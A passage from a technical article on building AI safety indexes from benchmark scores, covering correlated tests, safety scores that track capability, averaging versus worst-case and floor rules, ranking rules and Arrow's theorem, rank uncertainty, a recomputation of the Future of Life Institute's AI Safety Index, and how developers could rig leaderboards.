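Correlation also causes double counting. If two tests measure the same thing, with weights w₁ and w₂, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂. Suppose an evaluator standardises the two jailbreak tests and the weapons test from the earlier example and weights them equally. By the formula of Paruolo and colleagues, each jailbreak test has an influence of

(1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.66,

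and the weapons test has an influence of 1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.23. These influences add up to more than 1 because the jailbreak tests share much of their variance. Each jailbreak test counts almost three times as much as the weapons test, although all three have the same weight.

Real safety indexes contain overlapping benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five benchmarks. Three of them (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of Anthropic red-teaming prompts) test how models respond to harmful requests, and only one, BBQ, tests social bias. An equal average of the five would give harmful requests at least 60% of the weight and bias 20%. A developer could exploit this by adding near-copies of a test that its model passes easily. Adding three near-copies to an equally weighted battery of ten would raise the combined share of that test and its copies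 from 10% to 31%.

Dropping one test from every correlated pair is unsafe, because the two may measure different things. The OECD gives the example of two measures of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 but may still describe different things. Tests for biological and chemical weapons risks could be just as closely correlated, because careful developers do well on both, and dropping either would leave a dangerous gap. It is better to group the tests by kind of harm, give each group a weight, and divide that weight among its tests. Extra tests then make the group's score more precise without making the group count for more.

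### Safety scores that track capability

Many tests can also overlap with something that isn't in the index at all. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks simply measure general ability. They standardised the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component as a capability score. This is a good use of the method, because here the common factor is exactly what the researchers want. The component explained 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer:

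| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that users prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
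| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a developer could present a bigger model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. On BBQ, the correlation with capability was −37% for questions with too little information to answer and 77% for questions with enough information. The second kind serve as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that some developers report them as a safety result.

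Greater capability can raise some components of a safety index and lower others. If an evaluator averages safety scores from ETHICS, TruthfulQA and WMDP, a more capable model will tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the third. The index could easily rise while the model becomes more useful for building weapons.

The exact correlations are uncertain. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −31% would have a 95% interval of roughly −63% to 8%, but models from the same family aren't independent. A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off, and an index of harm to users should include that. An index of what a developer's safety work has achieved should leave the test out or adjust its score for capability. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's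 correlation with capability.

Later work supports the warning that capability and safety can diverge. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models from seven developers and found that safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents were gradually worse in newer models. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for working out which abilities each prompt in a benchmark measures. This is more useful to an index builder than one correlation for the whole benchmark, because the builder can remove only the prompts that mainly test general ability.

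## Averages, minimums and rankings as ways to combine scores

Once the scores have a common scale and weights, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. This rule determines how much a high score on one test can offset a low score on another, which is called compensation. Suppose two models are scored from 0 to 100 on the same three safety tests, where higher is better. Model A gets 99, 99 and 63, and model B gets 86 on all three.

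| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 87 | 86 | A |
| Geometric mean | 85.2 | 86 | B |
| Minimum | 63 | 86 | B |
| Arithmetic mean with a floor of 70 on each test | fails | 86 | B |
| Number of tests won | 2 | 1 | A |

Either developer could truthfully claim to have the safer model.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

An equally weighted arithmetic mean lets a point gained on one test make up for a point lost on any other, whether the falling score started at 95 or at 5. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

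G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₘ^wₘ.

A one-point change in xᵢ moves G roughly in proportion to wᵢ/xᵢ, so a point matters more when the score is low. At model A's scores, offsetting a one-point loss on the weak test takes a gain of about 1.6 points (99/63) on a strong one. If the weak score were 10, the gain would have to be about ten points. If it were zero, the index would be zero whatever the other scores were.

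Both rules belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₘxₘ^p)^(1/p).

The power mean with p = 1 is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. A and B tie at a p of about 0.45, so preferring one over the other implies a view on whether p should be above or below that value.

The geometric mean does little to expose weak spots in typical safety scores, which are mostly close to 100, despite its reputation for doing so. If a model scores 100 on nine tests and 90 on the tenth, the arithmetic mean is 99 and the geometric mean is 98.95. The geometric mean is barely lower, even if the tenth test is about weapons and the model failed on one prompt in ten.

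The geometric mean is worse than the arithmetic mean for combining failure rates because it lets a low rate in one category do more to offset a high rate in another. A model that fails on 10% of weapons prompts and 0.001% of tone prompts has a geometric mean failure rate of 0.1%. A model that fails on 1% of both has a rate of 1%, so it looks ten times less safe.

Sub-scores of zero also cause problems. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) min-max scales four sub-scores for twelve models and combines them with a geometric mean. The scaling gives the worst model on each sub-score a zero, which makes its composite zero even if it trails the next model only slightly. Qwen2.5-0.5B gets a composite of 0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100. The paper sensibly offers the composite only as a description.

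A common fix is to add a constant to each score before taking the geometric mean, then subtract it afterwards. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of how 135 countries govern AI, and the index's statistical audit adds 50 in this way. For scores of 0 and 100, that gives 36.6 instead of 0, against an arithmetic mean of 50. Adding 1 would give only 9, because a smaller constant lets a high score compensate less for a low one.

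### Minimums, floors and penalties

When the overall score is the minimum, a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another. Model A gets 63 whether its other scores are 99 or 64, so its developer can raise the overall score only by improving the model's result on its weakest test. That is reasonable if every test covers a severe harm. But if the battery also covers warmth and humour, a score of 40 for humour would become the model's overall score. Using the minimum also requires a scale on which 63 is equally bad on every test, which is hard to achieve when some scores are failure rates and others are judges' ratings.

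Floors are more flexible, because the evaluator can set a strict one for weapons, a loose one for sycophancy and none for warmth. Models that pass every floor can then be compared by their average scores. The drawback is that the result can depend heavily on where a floor is set. Model A fails with a floor of 70, but with a floor of 60 it passes and leads model B by a point. Chance can also decide whether a model near the floor passes. On a 200-prompt test, a model with a true score of 69 would measure 70 or more about 41% of the time. A floor for a severe harm should therefore apply to the true rate, with a clearance test to check whether the model meets it.

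A penalty lowers the index after the averaging. The Global Index on Responsible AI first computes an ordinary weighted average, with 60% for government policy on AI, 10% for the involvement of civil society and 30% for background conditions such as the rule of law. It then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how many times researchers documented the government using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy:

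| Documented uses | Multiplier | Final score if the average is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 72.8 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 72.0 |

The penalty affects 35 countries. It only partly stops better performance elsewhere from offsetting such failures. A government with an average of 80 and four documented uses still finishes ahead of one with an average of 71 and none. Adeleke and colleagues correctly write in one place that the failures are "not fully offset", but in another they write that the penalty ensures they are not offset. Each further use adds less to the penalty than the one before, and the fifth adds nothing. A secretive government may avoid the penalty altogether, since the researchers rely on public evidence.

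The format still has advantages for AI safety, because readers can see the penalty separately and it doesn't change the scores on individual tests. But a multiplier of 0.9 is far too mild for a severe failure. A cap would work better. For example, if no model with a confirmed weapons failure could score above 50, good results on other tests couldn't raise its score past that limit.

### The Systemic Risk Index

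*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets readers switch between an average and a worst-case score. Its Systemic Risk Index, published by the group EuroSafeAI, covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The index sorts the items into the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts first: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

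Each model answers every item in its original form and in five altered conditions. Four keep the request but change its wording, formality or framing, or add a prompt to reconsider the answer. The fifth places the request in a simulated workplace, with a system prompt, documents and some pressure to comply. The original doesn't count towards the score, because models may have memorised it in training. The worst-case score takes the lowest of the five results for each item and averages these minimums over the items.

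Worst-case scores are between 14.8 and 36.6 points lower than the averages. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
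| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have practically the same average score, but their worst-case scores are 14 points apart. Ranking by average and ranking by worst case put 148 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order, and no model moves more than two places. The rule therefore makes little difference when choosing between these models, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a model is safe enough.

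Even the worst-case version takes a minimum only across conditions, which leaves plenty of room for high scores to offset low ones. A model that fails completely on one of the 1,188 items loses less than a tenth of a point in an average over them. High scores on some of the four risks also offset low scores on others. Anthropic's overall worst-case score of 73.5 is the plain average of 85.7 for weapons, 73.3 for cyberattacks, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation.

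Readers can also add capability to the score, through a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is a capability score and the reader picks w. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60 gets 60. A less careful but weaker model, with 60 and 20, gets 69. This makes sense for an index of the harm a model could do, but not for one of what the developer's safety training has achieved.

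Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. These are the numbers who gave a 4 or 5:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
| I understand how that choice can change the reading of a ranking | 14 |
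| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

The volunteers felt more sure of what the number means than of its limits, even though the dashboard was designed to explain those limits. The study measured only what people said they understood, so some of the 20 may have been wrong, and a quiz would have been more informative. The volunteers were also recruited for convenience, and a result of 10 out of 21 is compatible with 28% to 68% of similar readers.

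### Why a minimum falls by chance

Part of the drop under worst-case scoring would occur even if no condition were harder than another. If a model passes each of five conditions 90% of the time, independently, it passes all five 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so its worst-case score is 31 points below its average.

A minimum therefore behaves like an any-alarm rule, because a single failure determines the result. It falls as the number of conditions grows. With 20 conditions, the same model would score 12%, so worst-case scores from two indexes aren't comparable unless they use the same number of conditions. A minimum across tests is biased in the same way, as was the highest failure rate among 40 tests in the earlier shrinkage example. Short tests have larger errors, so they produce the minimum more often than they should.

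Repeated runs separate chance from weakness. The evaluator runs each item several times in each condition, averages the runs within the condition, and only then takes the minimum. Here are three hypothetical models that all have an average of 90%:

| Model's behaviour | Worst case, 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every attempt with a 90% chance | 59% | 78% | 86% |
| Always fails half the items in one condition, passes everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% |
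| Always fails 10% of the items, whatever the condition | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With one run per condition, the first two models score about the same. With 100 runs, the first model's score is nearly back to its average, while the second model's score hasn't changed.

The Systemic Risk Index records one score per condition, so readers can't tell how much of each drop from average to worst case is due to chance. If Claude Sonnet 5 were equally likely to pass every item in every condition, its average of 88 would imply a worst case of about 52. The actual figure is 73, so some items must be consistently easier than others. But the size of the drop is still weak evidence of how sensitive a model is to wording.

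Running everything a hundred times would take a lot of compute, but other checks need fewer runs. One is to run a single unchanged prompt five times and take the minimum. If the score drops as much as it does over five different conditions, varying the conditions adds nothing to the drop. Another is to split the runs, using half to find the worst condition and the other half to measure it.

Random failures by the model still matter. A user who can ask five times has a 41% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first model in the table, so 59% is the right figure for that threat. Measurement errors also lower a minimum, but no real user benefits from them. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of good answers, a flawless model will fail 14% of items under a five-condition minimum. Faulty rewording has a similar effect, because the minimum takes its score from a faulty item whenever the model does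 worst on it. When Emmerson and colleagues had a person check 96 altered items, 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

### Rules that use only rankings

Some rules ignore the scores and use only the order of the models on each test. They treat tests as voters and models as candidates, which avoids having to put failure rates and ratings on a common scale. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose eight such rules for AI benchmarks, including these:

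- Plurality counts how often a model comes first.
- Borda gives a model one point for every model it beats on each test.
- Copeland compares models in pairs, and counts the rivals a model beats on most tests minus the rivals that beat it.
- The threshold rule prefers the model that comes last least often.

All eight rules rank model A above model B, because with two models and three tests they all reduce to a majority vote. They would still rank A first if its third score were 3 instead of 63. The threshold rule, which Rofin and colleagues base on the idea that the worst position matters most, also ranks A first because A comes last on one test and B on two. A rule that ignores the size of a failure is a bad basis for a safety verdict because it lets two narrow wins outweigh a severe failure.

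Voting rules also disagree with each other. Rofin and colleagues compared five of them with the arithmetic mean. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all five ranked the same system first as the mean did, but on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, three of the five ranked a different system first.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule of this kind can have every property one would want. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for AI benchmarks. With at least three models and three tests, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

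1. It produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of test results.
2. If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
3. No single test always decides the overall order by itself.
4. The overall order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each test, and not on any third model.

An example from Zhang and Hardt has three models, here called X, Y and Z, and nine tests. A fourth model, W, joins later.

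| Number of tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

A common rule ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that they win. This rule breaks the fourth condition because adding a model can change how two others rank against each other. At first X and Y are tied with ten wins each, and Z has seven. After W joins, Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, although X, Y and Z are in the same order as before on every test.

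Deciding each pair by majority would keep W from affecting the comparison between X and Y, but it breaks the first condition. X beats Y on six of the nine tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so whichever model the evaluator ranks first, another beats it on most tests.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves. An average on fixed scales ranks X and Y the same way whatever else is being ranked. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that knowing how strong each preference is doesn't help unless the strengths are comparable between voters. In a safety index, the weights have to make the scores comparable between tests. A rule that uses only rankings doesn't need comparable scores, but it is subject to the limits Arrow's theorem describes.

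### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily real benchmark rankings change. They scored each benchmark for diversity, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models alike and close to 1 if the rankings look random. They then searched for the change that most disturbed the overall ranking without altering the order of the models on any task. For benchmarks that use win rates, they started with the top 20% of models and added weaker ones. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order.

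More diverse benchmarks were less stable. In OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst change moved one model 86% of the way through the ranking. In SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, the largest move was 33%. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates.

These numbers describe the most damaging change that a computer could find, so ordinary changes would have smaller effects. The comparison also includes two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random rankings, which probably strengthen the correlation. For averages, part of the trade-off is unavoidable because adding random answers to a task has the same effect on the ranking as lowering its weight. If all tasks rank the models alike, changing the weights cannot alter the order.

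It is also debatable whether such a change is irrelevant in a safety battery. Lowering the weight of the weapons test is a decision about which harms matter, and the ranking should reflect it. A battery should cover different kinds of harm, and because that diversity usually makes the overall ranking fragile, it is better to drop the ranking than to narrow the battery.

### When consistent rankings exist

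Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of results, but real results are more structured. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three patterns in results that each guarantee a consistent ranking by majority vote. The first two guarantee this only if the number of measures is odd.

The most useful pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged on a line so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it in either direction. Safety tests could easily produce this pattern with models ordered from permissive to cautious. Scores on a test of harmful requests are highest at the cautious end, scores on a test of needless refusals are highest at the permissive end, and users' ratings may peak somewhere in between. A majority vote among these measures then gives a consistent order, with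 the model that users rate highest in first place.

Under group separability, every set of models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other, though which group ranks higher may vary by measure. Under near-consensus, the last pattern, any two measures differ in how they order at most one pair of models. Several jailbreak tests might come close to this.

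Gordienko and colleagues looked for circular majorities in results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with measures of accuracy, speed and answer length. When they searched across all 23 models, they found circular majorities in 51 subjects. When they took sets of three to five models and various sets of measures, the majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The results differ because a search through all 23 models has many more chances of finding a circle.

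The majority ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but it was consistent in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A battery that covers weapons, flattery and political bias is probably more like the second set of measures than the first, although nobody seems to have checked.

When there is no full ranking, the paper recommends looking for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator reports a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

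This is good advice for choosing an efficient model, but consistency is a weak requirement for safety. A majority vote between models A and B is consistent, yet it picks A no matter how badly A does on the third test.

### Does safety need a ranking?

Developers deciding whether to release a model, and regulators, need to know whether the model is within the limits for each severe harm. A ranking doesn't show this, because even the top-ranked model can exceed a limit. A customer does have to choose one model, but customers have different needs, so a single ranking won't suit them all.

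A model's average error rate on refusals depends on the mix of test items. For example, one model might answer 10% of harmful requests and refuse 1% of harmless ones, while another answers 1% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones. If 90% of the items are harmless, the first model makes errors on 1.9% of items and the second on 9.1%. If 90% are harmful, the two error rates swap. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and reports eight families of measures separately, leaving whoever deploys the model to propose a mix of requests and a weight for each kind of error.

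Some evidence suggests that an overall safety score may not measure anything stable. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a pre-registered study of six models on four safety benchmarks, found that the order of the models reversed from one benchmark to another. It estimated the reliability of any composite index from these data at 0.000, on a scale where 1 means the index separates the models perfectly. But six models and four benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.752, and an index near the top of that range would be fairly reliable, so the author goes too far in concluding that separate reporting is a mathematical necessity.

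The same study has a clearer example of how averaging can mislead. The author tested whether splitting a task among several calls to the model makes the answers more sycophantic. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose by about two percentage points on average across the six models, but it fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4.

Grades are an alternative to rankings. If every test uses the same grades, such as good, acceptable and poor, a model's overall grade doesn't depend on which other models take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ordering candidates by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the median is a poor choice for safety, because Model A's median score would stay at 99 even if its third score fell to zero. Using the lowest grade also satisfies the restated conditions,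 and it would reflect that drop.

The best approach is probably to grade each kind of harm separately, set floors for the severe ones, and repeat the tests enough times that the lowest grade isn't just bad luck. Customers can then rank the models that meet the floors by whatever matters to them. If the third test in the example is about weapons and the floor is 70, model A would be excluded from the ranking.

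## How far an index ranking depends on its builder's choices

In the earlier examples, changing the scaling, the weights or the combination rule alone reversed a ranking. The builder of a real index makes all these choices together and also decides which tests to include. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed varying such choices together. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the ranks move, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choice moves them most.

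### Recomputing the index many times

The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice in building the index, picks one option per choice at random, computes the index and records every model's rank. Repeating this a few thousand times produces a range of ranks for each model instead of a single rank.

The OECD tested how far rankings depend on such choices by repeatedly re-ranking 23 countries in the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which averages eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. Each round used one of three scalings, one of three weighting methods and the opinions of one of 20 experts, and combined the indicators by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or a ranking rule based on pairwise comparisons. A round could also leave out one indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their official rank. Those at the top and bottom moved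 less than those in the middle.

The choice of aggregation rule alone can change a country's rank substantially. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean, ninth under the pairwise rule and sixteenth under the geometric mean. It had about four times as many patents per person as Finland but scored only a fortieth as high on the spread of the internet, and a very low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one.

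To find which choice matters most, let Y be the average number of places countries move in a round, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The effect of Xᵢ alone is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear if everyone agreed on that choice. The formula is the earlier one for a score's influence on an index, with Y in place of the index and Xᵢ in place of the score.

A choice can also matter only in combination with others. The total effect includes these interactions. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every choice except Xᵢ were settled:

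Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

| Choice | Effect alone | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Combination rule | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Leaving out an indicator | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Scaling | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The effects in the middle column add up to about half of the variance, so the rest comes from combinations of choices. Many index builders check their work by changing one choice at a time, which would miss the effects of these combinations.

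When the OECD settled on the arithmetic mean and repeated the analysis for 72 countries, the ranking was much more stable. Most of the remaining movement came from the choice of weights and experts. The OECD concludes that an index is very unlikely to be robust if its builders disagree about the combination rule. Scaling hardly mattered in either analysis, but this may not hold for safety tests, where one very bad model can shrink the differences between the scaled scores of all the others.

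How much a ranking appears to depend on the builder's choices also depends on which options the analyst tests. An analyst can make an index look robust by varying the weights by only a few per cent, or arbitrary by including rules that nobody would seriously use. The list should contain only options that fit the purpose of the index. For example, if good results elsewhere must not offset a severe failure on one test, the list should exclude the plain average.

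### Confidence intervals for ranks

Even if everyone agreed on how to build the index, the ranks would still be uncertain because each score comes from a limited sample of prompts. The ranks are usually more uncertain than a reader would guess from the intervals around the scores.

Suppose ten models are ranked by score, with each score one point from the next and an independent standard error of one point on each. The fifth model's 95% interval extends just under two points either way, so it includes only the fourth and sixth models' scores. A reader might conclude that the fifth model's true rank is between four and six.

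The other models' scores have errors too, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2, or 1.41 points. Two models therefore differ significantly only if they are at least 2.8 points apart. Two models are significantly better than the fifth-ranked model and three are significantly worse, so its rank could be anywhere from third to seventh.

The ten models also form 45 pairs, which creates a multiple testing problem. Tukey's "honestly significant difference" method limits the chance of finding any false difference among all the pairs to 5%. With ten models, it requires a gap of about 4.5 points. By that standard, no model is clearly better than the fifth and only the last is clearly worse, so the interval for the fifth model's rank runs from one to nine.

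If b models are significantly better than a given model and w are significantly worse, the interval for its rank among n models runs from 1 + b to n − w. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that Tukey's method gives valid intervals for all the ranks at once. These intervals also identify the models that could be the best, which in the example are the top five. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) also reduces the problem to pairwise differences, but for data in which people choose a favourite from several options. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers an alternative for small samples, where the normal approximation can fail.

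Ranks are less certain in longer lists, because there are more pairs to compare and the scores are usually closer together. In *Inference for ranks with applications to mobility across neighbourhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) ranked commuting zones in the United States by how far children move up the income ladder. The ranks of the 50 most populous zones were fairly precise, but the ranks became much less informative when the researchers included every zone or used smaller areas. By contrast, it was fairly clear which countries had the best and worst school results. A leaderboard of hundreds of AI models is probably more like the full list of commuting zones, so an evaluator might do better to report a few tiers.

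An index builder can account for uncertainty from both the sampling of prompts and the builder's choices in one analysis by drawing a new bootstrap sample of prompts and a new set of choices in each round.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful case because the institute publishes enough intermediate results for outsiders to recompute part of it. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute collected up to June 3 and give each company a letter grade for each domain they review. They grade against absolute standards, so in principle adding a tenth company wouldn't change the other grades. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is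 the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
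| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The number of indicators in a domain still affects their weight. If reviewers weighed indicators equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1/60. A company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI would then count only two and a half times as much as its willingness to answer the institute's own survey. The four sets of safety benchmarks among the nine Current Harms indicators would together count for about 7%. The index therefore mainly measures how companies behave, and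 a high rank is weak evidence that a company's models do well on safety tests.

The next table recomputes the index from the letter grades under different rules:

| Company | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Average without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
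| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The letters only approximate the underlying scores. Every average in this table is 0.06 to 0.31 points below the published score, and Alibaba Cloud now ranks above Z.ai. This is probably because the index rounds each score down to a letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7. If so, an F can be any score below 0.7. Some of Mistral's Fs must be above zero, because its five F domains have to average at least 0.2 to produce its published overall score of 0.33.

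The geometric mean and the minimum both give zero to the six companies with an F in Existential Safety, so Meta and Mistral tie even though Meta's published score is four times as high. For the geometric mean, the tie arises partly because an F counts as zero. If each F counts as 0.35, the middle of its range, the geometric mean ranks all nine companies in the same order as the average of the letter grades. But someone who thinks a company without a credible plan for existential risk should fail outright might want the six-way tie.

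Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places under any weights, because each has a higher grade than every other company in all six domains. The same is true under any rule in which a better domain score never lowers the result and a better score in every domain always raises it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also secure, because OpenAI is ahead only in Risk Assessment, though both have a C+ there, and that domain would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first. No company has a lower letter grade than Mistral in any domain.

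The middle of the ranking is much less certain. If the ranking is calculated from the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms had about 39% of the weight instead of 17%, and xAI would rise from seventh to fifth if that domain were removed. It is unclear from the published scores whether xAI would pass Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but the scores imply that the three would be within about 0.14 points of each other.

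The Future of Life Institute also emphasises that no company scored above a C+. That result depends on weighting the six domains equally. Assuming that the letters work as described above, weighting each domain by its number of indicators would raise Anthropic's score to at least 2.74, a B−. The exact ceiling therefore doesn't mean much, but a B− is still mediocre, so the institute's broader criticism of the industry holds.

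Disagreement among the reviewers is another source of uncertainty, and nobody outside the institute can measure it because the individual grades are confidential. If four reviewers graded a domain, a one-step change in one reviewer's grade, such as from a D to a D+, would change the company's overall score by 0.0125. That is more than the published gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh place, and the institute has added two indicators to Current Harms, on major incidents and military use. xAI got an F in that domain, partly because of reports that people used its Grok model to make nude images of others, including minors. The failure may well deserve an F, but reviewers grade whole domains, so readers can't tell what xAI's rank would have been on the old indicators.

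### Training a model to top a leaderboard

A developer can also change a ranking after the builder has settled every choice, by training a model on the benchmark's own tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks it would have to train on to reach the top under four rules for combining scores. The calculation assumes that the model would get a perfect score on every task it trained on and that its other scores would stay the same.

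They used two sets of capability tests. One was MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models. The other was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model:

| Combination rule | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
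| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The arithmetic mean was the easiest rule to manipulate on MMLU and close to the easiest on BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach the top under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under win rates. With only 22 models, the 95% interval for the 14% figure runs from 0% to 32%.

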